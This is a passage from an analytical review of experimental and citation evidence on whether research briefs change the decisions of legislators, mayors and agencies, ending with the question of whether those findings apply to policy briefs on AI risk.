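The result for bills shows a change in what legislators proposed, not in what Congress decided. The researchers didn't report whether any of these bills became law. The two groups were also about equally likely to introduce bills on children and families, so the programme may have changed the wording of bills that legislators would have introduced anyway.

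How much a change in wording matters depends on where it appears in the bill. A sentence in the preamble saying that studies show one child in four has some problem doesn't change the bill's legal effect, but a clause restricting a grant to "evidence-based" programmes would change who gets the money if the bill passed. The coders counted both. They also counted bills that called for new research, which a legislator might do to put off a decision.

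The extra research may also have served to defend a position the office already held. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, studied congressional staff and science fellows, who are scientists working in members' offices for a year. They found that offices most often use scientific information to support established positions.

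The programme's supporters have gone further, describing it in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* as the first solution for increasing evidence-informed policymaking to be "experimentally proven effective". The trial showed that outreach can change what offices write into bills, which is an achievement in Congress, but it didn't test whether policy became better informed.

### Research language on social media

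The SCOPE trial by Scott and colleagues was much larger and measured something further from a decision. It randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails between spring 2020 and March 2021, and another 1,016 to receive none. Each email came in a researcher's name, linked to a short fact sheet on a problem the pandemic had made pressing, and offered to answer questions. On average, each fact sheet led to two real exchanges, such as a request for a meeting.

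The researchers searched the legislators' posts about COVID-19 for about 200 phrases associated with research. Legislators who got the emails wrote 24 per cent more posts containing at least one of these phrases (confidence interval 4 to 48 per cent). They averaged 1.59 such posts each over 16 months, compared with 1.36 for legislators who did not get the emails. Scott and colleagues estimate 789 extra posts in total. That is one extra post for about every 290 emails, assuming every legislator received all 75 and not counting emails to staff.

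Most of the difference came from terms such as "disparities" and "risk factors", which the fact sheets had used. Legislators could have picked up the vocabulary without changing their minds. Posts about producing or sharing new research fell by 69 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 31 per cent, apparently by misreading a ratio of 0.31). The researchers also didn't check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who cited bad data against masks would have counted as using research.

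Still, the emails evidently had some effect on what busy politicians said in public, and emails cost little to send. That may be enough for a group that wants better public discussion of a health crisis.

### When legislators brief each other

Zelizer also tested briefings by the legislators who wrote the bills. In the same Southern state, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members held meetings to discuss their bills. Each member put forward at least two, and staff drew one at random for the member to present. Sponsors explained how their bills worked and what they would cost, took questions from colleagues, and made personal appeals. One sponsor of a bill on drugs that reverse opioid overdoses told the group that his brother-in-law had died of one.

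The first experiment covered only 25 bills because many members didn't attend. Assigning a bill for discussion raised cosponsorship among legislators outside the sponsor's party by an estimated 4.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 3.9 per cent (approximate interval −0.5 to 9.3). It made no difference within the sponsor's own party. Zelizer suggests that legislators have more to learn about the other party's bills because they hear little about them and are therefore wary of them.

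Zelizer later published the study with a second experiment added. *Talking* (Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs, 2023) reanalysed the data from both experiments. With Zelizer's original method, discussion raised cosponsorship by 2.0 points overall, with an interval of about −1 to 5. The clearest gain, 5.9 points, was among members of the other party who had attended the meetings. Those who had stayed away barely changed. Lee-Whiting and colleagues also tried other methods, some of which gave somewhat larger effects, and judged the main findings robust.

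Discussion had no detectable effect on whether bills passed or attracted amendments. In the first experiment the estimated effect on passage was −5 points, but with only 25 bills the interval runs from about −40 to 30, so a large effect in either direction is possible. There are also reasons to expect a small effect. Most of the veterans' bills that failed in 2015 did so because of their cost, and adding a cosponsor doesn't provide funding. The scholarship bill for officer trainees also failed, probably for the same reason.

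Even a bill that wins support in this way can lose it again. In a case that was not part of the experiment, a Democrat presented a bill at a caucus meeting to require booster seats for children up to age 12. A Republican who attended cosponsored it. The bill passed the state senate unanimously and the house with two-thirds of members in favour, including most Republicans. While it was awaiting the governor's signature, conservative activists and talk radio attacked it as government interference in parenting. The legislature then recalled the bill and killed it, with two-thirds of the house now opposed. The Republican took his name off the bill, and his party's members also withdrew their support from the Democrat's other bills.

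## Whether new information leads governments to adopt a policy

Mayors can often adopt a policy without anyone else's vote, whereas a bill that a legislator signs can still fail. Experiments with mayors can therefore test whether research changes what a government does. In the best-known one, Hjort and colleagues tested whether Brazilian mayors would adopt an inexpensive policy after learning that it worked.

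### Tax reminders in Brazil

The policy was a letter reminding people to pay their local taxes. Mayors had told the researchers they wanted more revenue, and several randomised trials had found that reminders increase it. In Peru, a simple letter increased tax compliance by 10 per cent, and a letter adding that most people pay on time increased it by 20 per cent.

In October and November 2016, recently elected mayors went to Brasília for a convention run by the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that trains mayors and represents their interests. The experiment covered 1,818 of them, all from municipalities with 5,000 to 100,000 people. The researchers invited 881, chosen at random, to a session on raising local tax revenue, using email and text messages. The other 937 were not invited to this session but could attend the rest of the convention.

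A local instructor spent 30 minutes explaining what an impact evaluation is, showing a template letter and presenting the results of the trials. She recommended that the letter give the deadline, mention fines and audits, and say that most people pay on time. The mayors then asked questions for 15 minutes and left with a printed policy brief containing the same information.

Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent attended. Some of the others never received the invitation because their contact details were out of date. Fewer than 1 per cent of the control group attended.

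Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know whom the researchers had invited phoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81 per cent of them. In the control group, 32 per cent used some kind of reminder, such as a letter, text message or flyer. Attending the session raised that by about 10 percentage points. The effect of the offer was smaller, because most of the invited mayors stayed away:

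881 invited × 37.9 per cent = about 334 who attended

334 × 10 percentage points = about 33 additional municipalities using reminders

33 ÷ 881 = about 3.8 percentage points

That is one extra adoption for every 26 invitations, assuming the municipalities the interviewers couldn't reach behaved like the rest. *Measuring the impact of information on mayors' policy decisions*, by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, rounds the effect of the offer to 4 percentage points.

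The session led a minority of the mayors who attended to use reminders. If they would otherwise have used reminders as often as the control group, then out of every 100 who attended, about 32 would have used them anyway, 10 used them because of the session, and 58 didn't use them.

The estimate is also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of attending is roughly 0 to 21 points, so the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect of the offer could be anywhere from close to zero to one extra adoption for every 13 invitations. Hjort and colleagues couldn't observe whether the reminders brought in more tax.

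### What the mayors responded to

The estimated effect was almost the same whether interviewers asked mayors (11 points) or tax officials, who had not been invited to the session (10 points). This is some evidence that the session changed what municipalities did, and not only what mayors who attended said to please the researchers. Neither estimate is statistically significant alone, because each uses only part of the data.

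Some mayors may have adopted reminder letters simply because they learned that the letters existed. Hjort and colleagues reply that a third of the control group already used them, so the idea wasn't obscure. This only partly answers the objection, because the mayors who adopted the letters may have been the ones who hadn't heard of them before.

The evidence on beliefs is more useful here. The main estimate presented in the session was that reminders increase compliance by 12 per cent. When interviewers asked officials for their own estimates, the control group was off by about 7 points on average, and attending the session reduced that error by about 1.4 points. Tax officials' estimates improved about as much as mayors' did, so information from the session evidently spread within municipalities, perhaps because mayors could hand over the brief. The smaller errors suggest that officials took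 in some of the information, but they don't show that it led to adoption, because the interviews took place long after the decision and officials who had started sending letters could have learned from the results.

Another possible explanation is that the session made tax collection seem more urgent, and mayors then turned to a policy they already knew. The data weaken this explanation more than the other rival explanations. If it were right, mayors should also have tried other ways of getting people to pay, but Hjort and colleagues found no increase in the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, a common alternative. They also found more reminders with each of the three features the instructor had recommended, which a general concern about tax wouldn't explain.

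The experiment doesn't show whether the mayors needed the evidence. The instructor might have persuaded as many of them by just handing out the template and recommending it, since the session came from an organisation that mayors trusted, along with researchers from Columbia and Harvard. Testing this would require a group of mayors who received the recommendation without the research. If the recommendation was enough, a session promoting a useless policy might have persuaded just as many mayors.

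The brief's separate effect is also unknown, because every mayor who received the printed brief had just heard the talk. The researchers later emailed a link to the brief to invited mayors who hadn't attended, but relatively few links were clicked. If the brief led any of those mayors to adopt reminders, the 10-point estimate wrongly includes their decisions as an effect of the session.

### Sending a brief without a talk

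A Spanish experiment comes closer to testing a written brief. For *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (2024), García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues wrote to local politicians in towns with some tourism about a trial in which better Wikipedia pages had increased overnight stays by 9 per cent. They recommended adding photographs and information about festivals and landmarks, and linked to instructions.

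The experiment randomly assigned 5,678 municipalities to six groups. Three groups received a link to a policy brief with identical text but a different sender: a think tank that shared the local government's politics, a think tank from the other side, or a professor at the London School of Economics. Two groups instead received a link to an article from a newspaper on the same political side or the opposite one. The control group received nothing. Coders who didn't know which group a municipality was in then checked its Wikipedia page for the recommended kinds of edit between May and December 2022.

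Overall, towns that received the information were 38 per cent more likely than the control group to have such an edit, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). When the information came from the same political side, the increase was more than 65 per cent (p = 0.03). Information from the opposite side made little or no difference. Briefs and newspaper articles had about the same effect.

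The estimated effect of the professor's brief was nearly half that of a brief from a friendly think tank, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the professor's brief had any effect or whether it was less effective than the think tank's. A group that wants to reach politicians of every party therefore can't assume that one neutral sender will work as well as two partisan ones.

Politicians were equally willing to open the full brief or article whichever side it came from, but the source's politics seem to have affected how much policymakers believed the research. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers told 1,600 local policymakers about research showing that a policy that seemed beneficial did harm. Those who heard it from a think tank on the opposite side changed their beliefs less than those who heard it from a neutral one or one on their own side.

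This is better evidence than the Brazilian experiment that written information can change policy on its own, but the researchers did more than send a policy brief. They summarised the finding in the email, sent at least ten reminders over seven months, and hired a company to phone the town halls and say the email had arrived. Editing a Wikipedia page is also a very small policy that a councillor can carry out in an afternoon.

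### Emails and a personal adviser in Canada

If information is what policymakers lack, giving them more help with it might seem likely to achieve more. Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009), in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange strategies*, tested this in the Canadian trial of obesity emails that Petkovic and colleagues summarise. Of Canada's 141 public health departments, 108 took part, and the researchers randomly assigned 36 to each of three kinds of help:

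- Access to a website with research reviews and short summaries of their implications.
- The same website, plus seven weekly emails that each linked to one relevant review and its summary.
- The website and the emails, plus a "knowledge broker", a trained adviser who kept in regular contact, offered to visit and helped staff apply the research to their own plans.

The researchers asked one person in each department how much research had influenced a recent decision and which of 11 recommended practices the department was using. The practices included setting goals with participants, involving families and pressing schools for more physical education.

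Like the emails, the broker made no significant difference to how much departments said they had considered research, which was the main outcome. The number of recommended practices did change, as these averages calculated from the trial's estimates show:

| Help the department received | Practices before | Practices after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Website | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Website and emails | 5.5 | 6.9 |
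| Website, emails and broker | 6.5 | 6.1 |

The email group gained 1.7 more practices than the website group, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.0. But it had started one practice behind, so it finished only about 0.7 ahead.

The email group's gain is harder to believe because the departments assigned a broker received the same emails but showed no improvement. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the extra help may have diluted the message, or that brokers spent their time building skills that would take longer to have an effect. The email group's gain may also have been partly luck. About 30 per cent of the departments assigned a broker made little or no use of one, and in 30 per cent of all departments a different person answered the second survey, which adds a lot of noise.

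The emails helped a great deal in departments where staff said their organisation valued research highly, but the broker didn't help those departments at all. The broker seemed to help most where staff said their organisation valued research less. Perhaps the first group already wanted to use research but had no time to find it, while the others needed someone to show them how. The study was small for comparisons of this kind, so the finding needs to be replicated.

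Other trials in public health have been less encouraging. The systematic review *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health* examined five studies that measured changes in practice, and only the one by Dobbins and colleagues found a significant difference between groups.

### American cities that tested policies themselves

Governments that run their own trials should have the least trouble with missing information. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that uses behavioural science to improve public services. Each trial tested a "nudge", in this case a small change to a letter, email or other message meant to get people to do something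 such as pay a bill on time or apply to join the police.

Conditions for adoption were close to ideal. The messages cost little, city staff had helped design them, and lawyers and other officials had already approved them. After each trial, the city received a presentation and a non-technical report of a few pages, essentially a policy brief. Some staff still remembered the results years later, correctly in 14 of 15 cases.

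Even so, the cities adopted the new message after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 per cent. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the messages with a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25 per cent of those with no effect or a negative one. They adopted messages with larger effects somewhat more often than those with smaller effects, but the difference could be due to chance.

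What predicted adoption was whether the city had already been sending a similar message before the trial. The table shows how many messages the cities adopted:

| Result of the trial | City already sent a similar message | Message was new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive and statistically significant | 9 of 10 | 1 of 23 |
| Anything else | 5 of 11 | 5 of 29 |
| All trials | 14 of 21 (67%) | 6 of 52 (12%) |

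As the top row shows, cities nearly always switched to a better version of a letter they already sent if it had clearly worked. They hardly ever kept a new message, even when it had clearly worked, and they dropped two that had raised the desired response by more than 20 percentage points. So the evidence does seem to have mattered, but only where there was already a letter to improve. The numbers in the column for existing letters are small, and the difference between 9 of 10 and 5 of 11 is on the edge of statistical significance.

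DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A city that sends a yearly tax notice already has someone whose job is to send it, and changing the wording takes that person little effort. A new reminder needs someone to take on sending it every year. In 46 of the 52 trials with a new message, the city sent nothing afterwards, rather than a message with different wording.

Postage can't be the main reason for the gap, because it was about as large for emails and texts as for paper. The gap also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because better-run cities both send more letters and adopt more improvements. However, the researchers didn't randomise which messages were new, so departments that already sent letters may have differed in ways nobody measured.

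Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar behavioural units, to predict the results. On average, they expected existing messages to have an advantage of 11 percentage points, but the actual advantage was 55 points.

DellaVigna and colleagues asked 62 city employees to rate, from 1 to 5, how much seven kinds of support would help their city keep sending an effective message. The employees gave the highest rating, 4.25, to getting decision-makers to treat it as a priority, and the lowest, 3.16, to stronger evidence. One employee wrote that when managers don't expect evaluation work, "it falls off their priority list".

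The 27 per cent figure leaves out some influence. After about a fifth of the trials, cities reported using the ideas in other messages or running more trials of their own, and this was more common when the original result had been strong. These are the cities' own reports, but they suggest that staff learned something even from messages they dropped.

The Brazilian results seem to conflict with this, since most municipalities there didn't send reminders and some began to. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that 8.3 per cent of respondents in the invited group reported a letter with all three recommended features, compared with 5.2 per cent in the control group. The difference could come from municipalities that already sent plain letters and improved them, as the American cities did, or from municipalities that sent nothing and then copied the template. The share with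 plain letters hardly changed, which favours the second explanation, but the first fits at least as well under looser definitions of the recommended letter. The data can't distinguish between the two because nobody asked the municipalities what they had been sending before the convention.

### When a lack of information is the obstacle

These studies suggest that information is most likely to change policy when the policy costs little, the person who receives the information has the authority to act, opposition is weak and the change fits into something the government already does. None of the experiments randomly varied these conditions, so this conclusion is inferred from comparing cases where information changed policy with cases where it didn't.

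Cost is the condition with the least direct evidence, because researchers chose to study cheap policies. Hjort and colleagues picked reminder letters partly because letters are inexpensive and easy to send. In their other experiment, officials changed their beliefs about early childhood programmes, but nobody checked whether their municipalities started one. A mayor could believe in such a programme and still have no money for teachers. Most of the failed veterans' bills in Zelizer's study had the same problem.

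The contrast with legislatures arises partly because Brazilian mayors control how their municipality collects its taxes, so a mayor who is persuaded can have the letters sent. A legislator can add her name to a bill, but the bill still has to get through a committee, two chambers and a governor. A brief for someone who has to convince other people also needs to help her do that.

Opposition was weak in all these cases because no lobby campaigns against policies like tax reminders or adding photographs to Wikipedia. The Spanish results show that politics can still limit the use of evidence when the policy itself is neutral, since politicians ignored the same finding when it came from the opposing political side. They would probably be no more receptive to evidence for a policy that their own supporters disliked.

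An existing process is the factor with the strongest support, which comes from the American cities. The Canadian results are consistent with this. Every province and territory already required health departments to promote healthy weight in children, and departments could adopt many of the recommended practices by changing programmes they already ran. Officials in the study by Spohn and colleagues also preferred programmes that could use existing staff and budgets. Someone writing a brief therefore has reason to name the form, budget line or yearly notice that would change, and the office responsible for it.

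Even when all four conditions hold, the official also has to want the result. Brazilian mayors already wanted revenue when they learned about reminders. The Ethiopian officials studied by Agness and colleagues showed little interest in what citizens wanted, and didn't change their policies when they found out.

The simplest way to check whether a brief would help is to ask someone inside the government why it hasn't already adopted the policy. If nobody there knew that the policy worked, a brief may be enough. If officials knew but nobody had the job of carrying it out, another brief will probably have as little effect as the reports that the American cities received.

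## When research is cited without changing the decision

Few governments let researchers randomise who hears about a policy, so people who want to know whether research had an effect usually rely on citations, which are public and easy to count. For example, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, used Overton, a database that tracks 641,894 policy documents from the US federal government and think tanks, along with the research they cite.

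A citation is decent evidence that someone knew of the research and thought it worth mentioning, but it can mislead as a measure of influence. Tactical use produces citations even though the research had no influence. Research used conceptually has influence without being cited, and instrumental use can also go uncited, since someone who copies a reporting deadline from a brief into a bill has no place in the bill to cite the brief.

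These errors may not cancel out. If people cite research tactically more often on contested subjects, citation counts could be highest on the subjects where research changes the fewest minds.

### Two parties citing different research

Furnas and colleagues examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 left- or right-leaning think tanks. They classified each committee document by the party that controlled the committee, then checked whether the two sides cited the same scientific papers. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the papers were cited by both sides.

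That figure sounds more extreme than it is, because many papers had only one citation and so couldn't have had one from each side. The researchers estimated that 12 to 13 per cent of papers would have had citations from both sides if party made no difference. They also looked only at papers with at least two citations:

| Where the citations came from | Papers cited by both sides | Expected if party made no difference |
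| --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional committees | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| Think tanks | 20.5% | 50.6% |

The overlap is still only about half the expected rate. In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that the overlap was especially low in computer science, at 20 to 25 per cent of the expected rate, compared with roughly half in economics.

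The parties work on different issues, which explains some of the gap. But Furnas and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair about the minimum wage, only one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both documents. The left-leaning Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on jobs and labour supply.

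Citations alone can't show whether each side in the minimum-wage example chose its position first and then looked for support, or whether research shaped its position. The first explanation would fit with Akerlof and colleagues' finding that congressional offices mostly use scientific information to back established positions. But years of reading about inequality could have convinced one institute that distribution is the important question, and years of reading about employment could have convinced the other that employment is. In that case research would have influenced both of them a great deal. Furnas and colleagues leave the purpose of the citations as a question for future work.

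These citations may also come from witnesses rather than legislators. Much of the committee material is hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements, so a paper can enter the record because a professor cited it in testimony, whether or not any legislator paid attention to it.

### Comments that agencies cite and reject

Federal regulation is a better test because researchers can compare what an agency cited with what it changed. A US agency that wants to make a binding rule generally has to publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final rule. It publishes the final rule with a long explanation that summarises the comments and responds to them.

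In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time when agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text, according to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026). Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

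Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. They have good legal reason to. Levin (2025) explains in the *Yale Law Journal Forum* that courts have for decades considered whether an agency responded to comments when judging whether its rule is arbitrary. About ten years ago, the Supreme Court described responding as a procedural duty. Lawyers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) check comments for signs that the author might sue, according to EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*. An agency may therefore cite a comment most carefully when it intends to do the opposite of what the comment recommends.

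The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, an older study of economically important rules, supports this explanation. Agencies responded in much more detail to comments about a rule's legal basis than to other comments, but rarely changed the policy because of the legal comments. Overall, agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when the request was only for clearer wording, and much less often when it was for a different policy.

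Love's result doesn't mean that two-thirds of the cited comments had no influence. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, proposed that companies disclose more when they buy back their own shares. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) describes how Senators Marco Rubio and Tammy Baldwin wrote to support making companies explain their reasons. The SEC cited their view and kept the disclosure requirements largely as proposed, although the US Chamber of Commerce and others wanted weaker ones. The SEC might have changed the requirements more if nobody had defended them.

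We also can't credit the comments with every change that did happen. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used AI models to break EPA rules down into separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and to match each one with the comments that addressed it. They found comments on only 684 of the 12,243 obligations in the drafts. The EPA revised about half of the obligations, so even if it had revised all 684, roughly nine in ten of those it revised would have had no matched comment. The software may have missed some comments, and some of the revisions were only editorial. Still, agencies evidently revise their drafts a lot for other reasons, and some changes that follow a cited comment would have happened without it.

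Citation and influence sometimes go together. *Comments that Count* (2026), a study of SEC rules on corporate governance, found that letters from public companies were more likely to be cited and to be followed by material changes in the direction the companies wanted. This is a correlation, but it is more informative than a citation count because the study also looked at whether the rules changed.

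Anyone who counts citations should also account for the length of the comments. Kinnard found that the SEC cited members of Congress more often when their comments were longer, and that committee chairs had no advantage over ordinary members. He takes this as a sign that the SEC responds to useful information. He may be right, but longer comments also make more points that the agency has to answer.

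### The evidence people send to AI regulators

Researchers can't yet repeat Love's study for AI on any meaningful scale, because many federal requests for comment on AI haven't led to a regulation. Tran and colleagues studied the evidence people submit to the agencies, which is an earlier step in the process.

The researchers began with 40 dockets (public files for proposed rules or requests for information) from 10 agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Together the dockets had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, which they considered unlikely to have much substance. They also removed mass mailings and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

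The researchers then had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract each sentence that cited something, along with its source. To check the model, they marked 4,813 citation passages by hand in 101 comments. The model found 81 to 90 per cent of them, depending on the type of passage, and 80 to 82 per cent of what it extracted was correct.

They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites. They classified most of them using simple rules and databases of academic work. Another model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web for 2,714 that remained, and the researchers coded about half of those by hand because the model's confidence was too low. Finally, they looked up who wrote each research article and whether it had passed peer review by the date of the comment.

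Businesses filed the most comments of any group (709), but they cited less than every group except individuals. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. The table shows how many the other groups included for each one in a business comment of the same length:

| Type of commenter | All sources | Research articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
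| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |

The figure of 5.6 for government bodies could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14. Trade associations cited research about as rarely as businesses did, but they cited legal sources more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing from experience and associations providing the legal sources.

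Preprints, which are papers released before peer review, made up 41.9 per cent of all citations to research (1,867 of 4,451). The share didn't differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 separate preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more may follow because many were recent. In Furnas and colleagues' data, preprints were under 2 per cent of the papers that only one party's committees cited. Those data cover every field and end in 2021, so the comparison is rough, but people who comment on AI policy clearly use much newer and less settled research than Congress has been used to.

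### Citing one's own work

More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 averaged 55 each, while the other 741 averaged about two. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

Universities cite their own research most often, according to Tran and colleagues' figures, although their discussion says that businesses do. Of the research papers that universities cited, 40 per cent were their own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. Businesses stand out for citing their own preprints, which made up 64 per cent of their self-citations, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

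A laboratory that has run the only test of some risk should cite its own test. But an official who sees the same organisation's results in several dockets may mistake them for a broad body of evidence.

The researchers were looking for "information capture", where companies gain control over a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else can check. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow this, but that does not clear industry of capturing regulators.

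The theory is about sheer volume, and comparing comments of equal length leaves out the advantage of being able to write more. A company can also supply internal test results without citing anything. And as Tran and colleagues point out, AI companies have other channels, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

The study also can't show whether this evidence influenced an agency. The researchers chose dockets that had led to a government response, but they didn't trace what the responses drew on. They didn't examine what each citation was for, so a paper that a commenter attacked counted the same as one she relied on. They also left out reports attached to comments, so the evidence in an attached policy brief wasn't counted.

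### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using the American political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between issue advocates and honest brokers. An issue advocate uses expertise to narrow the options towards the one she favours, while an honest broker tries "to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" (Pielke, quoted in Adler 2007, *Devaluing Science*) and leaves policymakers to choose by their own values.

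In a brief on AI accidents, for example, an advocate would argue that companies should have to report them within three days. A broker would compare that rule with a longer deadline, a voluntary scheme and no scheme, and explain what each would cost and what it would miss.

Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as honest brokers because they cited every type of source, and businesses as issue advocates because they cited little. Citation patterns are weak evidence for these labels, since a campaign group can cite research, statutes and government reports that all support the same demand. To tell the two roles apart, one would need to know which options each comment endorsed, and the researchers acknowledge that their data don't record this.

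There are reasonable arguments for experts acting as advocates. A review of Pielke's work in American Scientist connects this role to James Madison's view of democracy, in which many interests compete and experts argue for a side like anyone else. Busy officials often want a recommendation, and most guides to policy briefs tell authors to make one. Pielke accepts in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* that a broker is sometimes unnecessary because advocacy groups together already cover the available choices.

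Often they don't. One side may have far more money, or the best option may be one that no group has thought of. Pielke thinks brokers are most useful when politics is gridlocked or an issue requires very specialised expertise. His main complaint is about what he calls the stealth issue advocate, who presents advocacy as if it were pure science. He has accused the UN's climate science panel of this, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*

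The usual objection to the honest broker is that nobody is wholly neutral. A two-page brief can't include every option, and choosing which to include requires judging what matters. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* argues that all analysis serves some constituency. It proposes instead the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who admits to having a side but tries to help solve the problem rather than narrow the options.

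The objection is correct, but the two roles still differ. A writer can list the options she left out, say which one she prefers, and ask an opponent whether the brief describes the opponent's option fairly. These steps make it easier for a reader to disagree with the brief. The advocate's brief will probably be cited more, since people who already agree with it can quote it.

### Influence without citations

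Weiss thought research has most of its effect through slow absorption, which she called "creep" and which citation counts miss. Officials hear about research from colleagues, consultants, conferences and newspapers, usually without the details. They remember a general idea about what causes a problem, or which parts of it a government could change. Over the years, enough people absorb the idea that it becomes part of how everyone discusses the subject, even those who have never read the research. Weiss called this enlightenment, though she warned that oversimplified and mistaken findings spread in the same way.

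Crowley and colleagues' results for conceptual use are consistent with Weiss's account, and so is the vocabulary that legislators picked up in the SCOPE trial. But the estimates that Nakajima showed to officials had lost most of their influence six weeks later. Weiss could answer that people remember the idea after they forget the number, but Nakajima's experiment didn't test that.

That answer illustrates the main objection to her argument, which is that it is hard to refute. Supporters can credit the research if a policy changes ten years later, say it is too early to tell if the policy hasn't changed, and explain that the theory predicts officials won't remember the research. A group whose briefs have achieved nothing visible can always say that it is changing how people think. A run of accidents could also lead academics to study a risk and officials to worry about it at the same time,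 without the research having influenced the officials.

A group could test a narrower version of the claim by naming the idea it wants to spread, briefing a random half of legislative offices, and asking all of them an open question about the problem a year later, without mentioning the brief. If the briefed offices brought up the idea more often than the others, the brief would have had a conceptual effect, even if nobody remembered reading it.

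Such a test would still miss some of the influence Weiss had in mind. An idea that spread between colleagues, as the content of Zelizer's briefings seems to have done, would also reach the control group. The more widely the idea spread, the smaller the measured difference could become. Randomising whole states would reduce the problem, but Purtle and colleagues' email trial showed that 50 states are enough to detect only very large effects.

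## Whether these findings hold for briefs on AI risk

Only one of the experiments described so far was about AI. That was Schiff and Schiff's email trial, and it measured clicks and webinar attendance, not decisions. Anyone who expects a brief on AI risk to change what a government does is therefore arguing by analogy from cases like tax reminders and veterans' bills. ("AI risk" here means the chance that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, through accidents, misuse or loss of human control.) The analogy depends on four assumptions:

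- Policymakers don't yet have firm opinions on the subject.
- No organised group is working against the proposal.
- The brief asks for something cheap and specific.
- The evidence shows that the proposal works.

All four were roughly true of the tax reminders. How true they are of a brief on AI risk depends greatly on what the brief asks for.

### Whether legislators have already made up their minds

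In Beynon and colleagues' trial, the brief helped most with readers who started without an opinion. Many American legislators were probably in that position on AI in December 2021, when Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators. They got 129 responses from 44 states, a rate of just under 2 per cent. Of those who answered, 65 per cent thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. On other questions the parties were sometimes close and sometimes far apart:

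| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation of AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The survey is weak evidence of agreement between the parties. Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so a gap between the parties had to be around 18 points to be statistically significant. Some of the agreement also means little, because the 96 per cent who supported the "careful management" of AI were not committing to any particular policy.

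The same researchers followed four AI bills that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. The Idaho bill originally required proof that software used to score defendants before trial was free from bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

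In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI became a dispute about racial discrimination. Ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, some of the Republicans who had fought that bill voted for a stricter one, which paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics testified, all in favour, whereas none had testified on the first bill. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped, and in their survey both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. But the bills also faced different opponents, as the insurers were united while facial recognition companies had little support from the agencies that used their products. Two bills aren't enough to tell these explanations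 apart, and neither was about catastrophic risk.

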